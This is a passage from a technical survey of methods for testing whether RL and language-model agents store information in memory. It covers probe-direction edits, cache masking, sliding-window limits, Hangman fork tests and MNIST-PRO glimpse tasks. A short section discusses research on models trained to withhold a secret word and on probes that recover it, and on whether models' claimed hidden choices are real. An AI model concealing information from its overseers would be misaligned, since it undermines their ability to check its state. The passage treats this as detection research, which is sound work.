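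This is strong evidence that the hidden state contains usable information about the house, but less direct evidence of how the first agents navigated. The second agents had trained to navigate with donated memories, so they may have learned to exploit information that the first agents carried but rarely used. The experiments that limited k are better evidence of the first agents' own reliance on memory.

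### Removing or shifting the probe's direction

Both remaining interventions can miss a value that the agent is using. Suppose a network stores a two-way cue as +1 or −1 in each of two units, and that unrelated inputs disturb the second unit twice as much as the first. The best linear probe will then weight the first unit four times as heavily, because the weights depend on the square of the disturbance. Suppose also that the output layer reads only the second unit and chooses left when it is negative and right when it is positive. The table starts from a cue of −1 and ignores the disturbances.

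| Hidden state | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Probe's score (4 × unit 1 + unit 2) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −1 | −1 | −5 | Left |
| After removing the probe's direction | 0.18 | −0.71 | 0 | Left |
| After shifting along the probe's direction | 1.35 | −0.41 | 5 | Left |
| After adding the difference between the average states for the two cues | 1 | 1 | 5 | Right |

Removal eliminates the signal that the probe detects, but the second unit keeps 71% of its signal. The shift produces a probe score as strong as a genuine +1 does, but the agent still goes left. An experimenter who tried only these two edits would wrongly conclude that the agent ignores the cue.

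The last row shows a better way to choose the edit, which is to use the difference between the average states for two values. This difference includes every unit whose average activity changes with the value, whereas a probe concentrates on the units that are easiest to read. It may also include changes in other variables correlated with the value, so the episodes for each value should be alike in everything else.

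To remove a stored value, the experimenter can keep removing directions until no new probe can read it. The experimenter has to do this at every step, or the network may rebuild the value from a surviving copy. But repeated removal also erases other information, as Wu and Xiao found when they tested whether their agents represent garbling separately from the token the channel delivered.

They used the repeated removal of token directions described earlier. After one round, garbling was still readable, with balanced accuracies of 0.892 at t = 2 and 0.693 at t = 4, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Surviving token information could explain this, because comparing the intended token with the delivered one reveals whether the channel garbled it. By the last round, balanced accuracy for garbling had fallen to between 0.528 and 0.541, but too little of the hidden state was left to interpret the result.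 They do not claim that the garbling signal is separate from the token information.

That test measured only what probes could read. Removal would face the same difficulty if applied to behaviour, because an agent that has lost most of its hidden state will fail regardless of which information it was using. The experimenter should therefore remove the same number of random directions for comparison, and check that behaviour unrelated to the value survives. In the communication game, removing the directions that encode the agent's own state should disrupt the actions that depend on that state, but not those that depend on its partner's state.

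### A failed shift

In *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, Calvin Cao (2026) tried to change what an agent appeared to believe about its partner. Two agents share a small grid with three corridors, each leading to a possible goal. Each agent knows its own goal but not its partner's, and both lose reward if they collide in a corridor. Cao trained a recurrent network to control the agents and fitted a linear probe to predict the partner's intended corridor.

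At the start of an episode, the probe did no better than chance, and its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false predictions, was 0.344. Its accuracy reached 75.5% by step 4, and its F1 score reached 0.903 at step 5. Cao then added the probe's weights for one corridor to the network's memory during an episode, scaled to the size of the memory. This slightly changed the agent's action probabilities at that step but not its long-run behaviour. Only the edit for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than adding a random vector, at 1.35 times the size.

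Cao's explanation resembles the two-unit example, in that the direction that best predicts the partner's route need not be the one the policy uses. Cao also suspects that the network spreads the information over many dimensions, and that a distant goal, such as a choice of corridor, is less closely connected to the next action than a single planned move is.

Other explanations are possible. The agent learns about its partner by watching it move, so the next few observations could correct a false belief. If the value were masked, nothing would correct the belief, so masking is useful for interventions as well as for probes. The agent also has its own goal, so its partner's route may matter only when the two are about to collide. Finally, the edit was as large as the memory it changed, and could have pushed the network into states where no direction has its usual effect.

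Cao raises a different doubt about the probe. Both agents run on the same network, so an apparent belief about the partner could be a by-product of the shared weights. Training two separate networks would rule this out. Swapping the agent's memory would be a good next intervention because it doesn't depend on finding the right direction. If the swap didn't change the agent's behavior either, the case that it doesn't use the information would be much stronger.

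### Changing the value through the input

An experimenter can avoid unnatural hidden states by letting the agent update its own memory. Wu and Xiao trained five more pairs of agents in a version of their game where, in 40% of episodes, one agent's state changes at t = 2 or t = 3. The agent sees the new state for one step, and the correct actions change immediately. By then it has already told its partner about the old state.

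After a change, the agent became 52 percentage points more likely to speak. Within two steps of the update, its partner revised its actions to fit the new state in 93% of cases. To check that the message caused this, Wu and Xiao replaced it before it reached the partner. Replacing it with silence lowered the partner's accuracy by 39 points, and using the token for the old state lowered it by 14, though the 95% interval was 1 to 26.

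The agents had trained with such changes, so unfamiliar states are not a concern here. However, the new value arrives through the input and a new message. The result is therefore evidence that agents update what they have stored, but only indirect evidence about the hidden state during steps when no new information arrives.

Wu and Xiao filled part of that gap with a measurement from the original game. They replaced a single incoming token with one that the same sender had sent in another episode, then looked at the receiver's choice two decisions later in cases where no newer message had arrived. The probability of a correct partner-state action fell by 0.45. Since the receiver had no newer message to act on, the false token must have been acting through what the receiver had stored.

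## Running the test on attention-based and language-model agents

Most language models are transformers. Unlike a GRU, a transformer can keep a record of its past inputs, called the context, and retrieve information from it through attention. For each input, every layer computes a key vector, which works like a label, and a value vector, which holds the content. To process a new input, the layer computes a query from it, compares the query with all the keys, and averages the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best.

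If a transformer plays the button task with all ten inputs in its context, attention can read the symbol directly from x_0 at t = 9, because the mask doesn't change x_0. A perfect score then shows that the agent can retrieve the symbol from a stored input, but not that it carried the symbol through the delay in a fixed-size state, as a GRU has to.

Attention also makes probes and transplants harder to interpret. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that models reading about objects moved between boxes don't keep a running record of every box. A box's contents become readable at the end, once the question has named it. So a probe at t = 5 could score at chance on a transformer that will answer perfectly at t = 9. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), copying the states of the last eight items into another run transferred a running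 count, but copying only the last one, two or four transferred nothing, so transplanting a single position would have missed the memory.

### What to remove from each kind of agent

| Agent | Where the symbol can survive | What to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one input at a time and keeps nothing | Nowhere in the network | Nothing, since the 1/K limit already applies |
| Sliding window with cached activations | The cache entry for x_0, then later entries computed from it | The entry for x_0, by making the delay longer than the window |
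| Full context with cached activations | The entry for x_0 and all later entries | The entry for x_0, by blocking attention to it |
| Recurrent or state-space layer alongside attention | The recurrent state and the cache | The cache entries that could hold the symbol, leaving the state intact |

The cache in the table stores the keys and contents that the network has already computed, to avoid recomputing them. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) point out in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* that the past inputs and the fixed weights completely determine these entries. But above the first layer, the entry for x_5 may include information that attention has copied from x_0, and blocking x_0 leaves any such copies in place.

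In *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, Wu and Shomali (2026) gave models lines such as "Box F has the needle", followed by an instruction to swap the contents of two boxes. They then blocked attention to the lines that named the objects, leaving only the swap instruction readable. When asked what a box now held, three unmodified models were right at most 6% of the time. Training a small add-on that changed only how the model read the cache raised accuracy to 75–100%. The same training with the object lines visible left accuracy at 25% or below.

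The add-on can't have put the information in the cache, because the unmodified model had computed every entry. The models apparently used those entries mainly as pointers. In a version with variables, Wu and Shomali replaced the cache entries for "a = b + 1" with entries for "a = c + 1" from another run. In 64% of cases, the unmodified model then answered with c + 1, using the value of c from the run that received the new entries. Hiding the line that gave c's value reduced that rate to zero.

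A low score after blocking x_0 therefore doesn't show that the rest of the cache has lost the symbol. To get a control with no information about the symbol, the experimenter has to delete the symbol from x_0 and recompute everything that follows. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they probed for memory-control signals, recomputing hidden states from only the task instructions and the two latest exchanges. The score of their probe for the need to compress fell from 0.829 to 0.776 (guessing scores 0.5), so most of that signal didn't depend on older history.

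### Past the edge of a sliding window

The score limits derived earlier for finite windows assume that the agent recomputes everything from the raw inputs in its window. An agent that keeps cached activations can exceed those limits. *Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) explains that each layer reads what the layer below computed, which may already contain information from earlier inputs. With L layers and a window of W inputs, information can travel at most L(W − 1) steps.

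For example, a two-layer transformer with a window of four can read the symbol directly until t = 3, and indirectly, through first-layer outputs from earlier steps, at t = 4, 5 and 6. From t = 7 on, it can't beat chance, however well it is trained. Like the earlier window limits, this one holds only if the agent doesn't see its own past actions.

DeLise and Cromelin gave five language models a secret code, followed it with filler text, and limited the cache to 512 positions. The models then had to pick the code from four candidates. When the code was one position beyond the final window, all five chose correctly every time, but only because the cache still held the code's entry while they processed the last input. One position further on, that entry was gone, and accuracy ranged from 32% for the smallest model to 100% for Muse Glimmer, with Mistral 7B at 97%. With a longer phrase introducing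 the code, Mistral 7B and Muse Glimmer still scored 89% and 96% at ten positions beyond the window. Recomputing the last 512 positions from raw text reduced average accuracy to about chance.

Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026), in *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*, seem to find the opposite. They tested Mistral 7B with its normal window of 4,096 tokens (the short pieces into which language models divide text). The model reproduced a five-digit key in all 72 trials where the key lay within 4,089 tokens of the end, but in none of the 62 where it lay 4,098 or more away, even though the model's theoretical reach is about 131,000 tokens. With the window switched off, it found the key at every position they tried in prompts of about 8,000 tokens, so the window caused the failures.

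The two studies used different versions of Mistral and different window lengths, but the difference in how they scored answers probably matters most. A faint trace may be enough for a model to rank the right code above three others, but not to write out five digits. In a masking test, the experimenter should therefore compare the model's scores for the K possible answers before concluding that no information got through.

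A recurrent layer has no such distance limit. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a model that feeds its top layer's state back in at the next step, so information can persist after its source has left the window. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, trained language models with both a carried state and a sliding cache. To find out which one holds a value, the experimenter has to clear each separately. Comparing the scores of models with and without a carried state isn't enough, since recurrent agents in the same paper also did better at Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which the whole board is always visible. They apparently did better because they could continue planning from one step to the next.

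### Hangman and the missing secret

Chat systems feed the whole conversation back to the model at every turn, so the model can still attend to any value in the text. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) keep the value out of the conversation by having the agent choose it. In one task, the agent thinks of a word and a player guesses letters. In another, the agent plays a patient with an undisclosed illness and the player asks about symptoms.

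They prove that an agent can't do this reliably if its replies depend only on the public conversation. Suppose the player has uncovered "_ _ z z" and guesses A. The agent must reveal an A if the word is "jazz" and reject the guess if the word is "fuzz". The conversation is the same in both cases, so the agent gives each reply with the same probability in both and can't always be right for both words. This is the same argument as for memoryless agents, with the conversation in place of the current input.

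The argument holds only if the secret varies between games. An agent that chose "jazz" every time would never contradict itself, because its weights would store the word, and the theorem as stated does not account for this agent. The exception matters in practice because the models in the Hangman study tended to choose the same few secrets, as Kocakir and Ugurdag note. They recommend drawing the secret with a random number generator.

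To test whether an agent holds a fixed secret, Baldelli and colleagues copy the conversation after four turns. In one copy, they ask the agent to reveal its secret. In each of five others, they ask whether the secret is a particular candidate. All five candidates fit the conversation so far, and one is the secret the agent revealed. The agent passes if it confirms the revealed secret and rejects the other four candidates.

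An agent can pass this test by chance. If it chooses independently in each copy from n equally likely candidates, it passes with probability (1/n)(1 − 1/n)⁴, which is at most about 8%. An agent with a strong favourite among the remaining words will pass more often. The table gives the percentage of 50 Hangman games that each design passed.

| Memory design | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
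|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Four retrieval systems | 0–6 | 6–14 | 2–6 | 2–8 |
| All private reasoning kept | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Private note, model decides when to rewrite it | 50 | 72 | 12 | 78 |
| Private note, rewritten as a fixed step | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

The retrieval systems store facts and summaries from the conversation and bring back whatever seems relevant, but they can't bring back the secret because it never appears in the conversation. A private note works because the model writes down the word it has just made up, and the program puts the note into the prompt at every later turn. Attention can then read the word just as it reads a symbol left in the context. The notes usually stayed under 100 tokens, about a tenth of the number needed to keep all the private reasoning.

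The illness task was harder. Agents that rewrote their notes as a fixed step passed 70%, 96%, 18% and 56% of the time, in the table's order of models. Qwen3 32B often revealed the illness in conversation. One retrieval system reached 50% with GPT-OSS 120B, perhaps because the symptoms led the model to the same default diagnosis in every copy.

The fork test measures whether an agent sticks to one secret across several possible continuations of a conversation. A hidden-state probe could find a word in the network without showing that the agent would stick to it. The fork test doesn't show where the secret is stored, but an experimenter could find out by changing "jazz" to "fuzz" in the note and checking which word the agent then sticks to.

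### Values that a model claims to have chosen

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for an unwritten choice by asking models about it. They told models to secretly choose one of ten numbers and answer yes/no questions. After each turn, they copied the conversation and asked in the copy which number the model had chosen. GPT-4o's answer changed on 43% of turns, which they interpret as a drifting internal belief.

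In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) argues that the model had not made a choice that could drift. If every run begins with the same ten options and the model answers only "DONE", the text and the network's state are identical in every run. If one run later names 3 and another names 7, the difference must have arisen after that point. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B spread their answers across the ten options. When Shkolnikov put a specific choice in the prompt and labelled it secret, both models gave that choice about 99.9% of the probability, and the drift almost disappeared.

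A linear probe on the state after "DONE" would do no better, because it would receive the same vector in every run and could only predict the most common later answer. If the list of options varied between runs, a probe might beat chance by predicting which option the model tends to favour on each list, but that would be evidence of a preference, not evidence that the model had made a choice.

Probes can find an unspoken word if training has put it in the weights. The models in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) had learned to withhold a secret word, which appeared in only 3 of 384 transcripts. Researchers could still recover it from the network's activations before the model began to reply. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that linear probes identified such words almost perfectly in some settings, even where the model's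 output layer didn't rank them highly. These results show that a network can represent a word it doesn't write, but the weights supply that word again in every conversation, so the model doesn't need to carry it from one turn to the next.

Consistent answers don't prove that an agent has stored a choice either. Kocakir and Ugurdag study a game in which the player guesses a five-digit number and the host scores each guess. They simulated a host that picks a new number at every turn from those that fit all its previous answers. It never contradicts itself, and its games last 5.92 guesses on average, the same as an honest host's. ChatGPT Voice, by contrast, contradicted itself by the seventh turn in all five games they played with it in November 2026. In one game, its first six answers left only 73685 possible, and it then rejected that number.

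They also warn that some newer interfaces keep a model's hidden reasoning between turns. An experimenter who wants to test the model without a private record has to discard that reasoning and switch off any long-term memory feature.

### MNIST-PRO

With images, a test can require the agent to build up the information it remembers. *MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) has the agent identify handwritten digits through a small window that covers about 8% of a one-digit image. The agent moves the window until it is ready to answer. In one condition it keeps every glimpse. In the other two it keeps only the current glimpse and its own written record, which is either free-form notes or notes with a map of grid coordinates.

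As a control, the researchers showed each model the whole image. They also assembled the glimpses that the note-taking agents had collected into one picture and asked the model to read it. The table shows percentage accuracy on one digit and on two digits for five of the ten models. Guessing would score about 10% on one digit and 1% on two.

| Model | Whole image | All glimpses kept | Written notes | Notes and grid map | Note-takers' glimpses, assembled |
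|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98 / 97 | 65 / 22 | 54 / 6 | 57 / 28 | 81 / 51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 / 97 | 38 / 5 | 56 / 20 | 53 / 14 | 87 / 35 |
| Claude 5 Opus | 93 / 91 | 43 / 13 | 41 / 13 | 36 / 15 | 76 / 67 |
| Claude 5 Fable | 95 / 89 | 47 / 15 | 38 / 18 | 45 / 23 | 81 / 69 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88 / 82 | 37 / 1 | 29 / 0 | 32 / 1 | 55 / 6 |

The whole-image scores show that the models can recognise the digits, but the score on the picture assembled from an agent's glimpses is a fairer upper limit for its memory, because the agents often stopped before seeing the whole image. Claude 5 Opus rose from 13% to 67% on two digits when shown the same glimpses assembled into one picture, so most of its lost accuracy came from recording, combining or interpreting them.

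The scores don't show whether images or notes make the better memory, because the agents also explored differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with notes on one digit, but it also saw 74% of the digit's strokes, compared with 58% when it kept every glimpse. Notes can also preserve mistakes. In 17 of 39 two-digit cases that the researchers examined, Gemini 3.7 Flash had recorded a wrong digit, and in 15 of those the error remained in its final answer.

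Toh and colleagues can measure whether the agent collected enough evidence and could make sense of it afterwards, which a hidden-state probe can't do. They also don't need the activations, which companies generally don't release for models like these. When they let Gemini 3.7 Flash use files and run code, it wrote programs to stitch its glimpses together and reached 88% on one digit and 63% on two. It also took about twice as many steps as in the ordinary one-digit conversation, so better record-keeping may explain only part of the gain.
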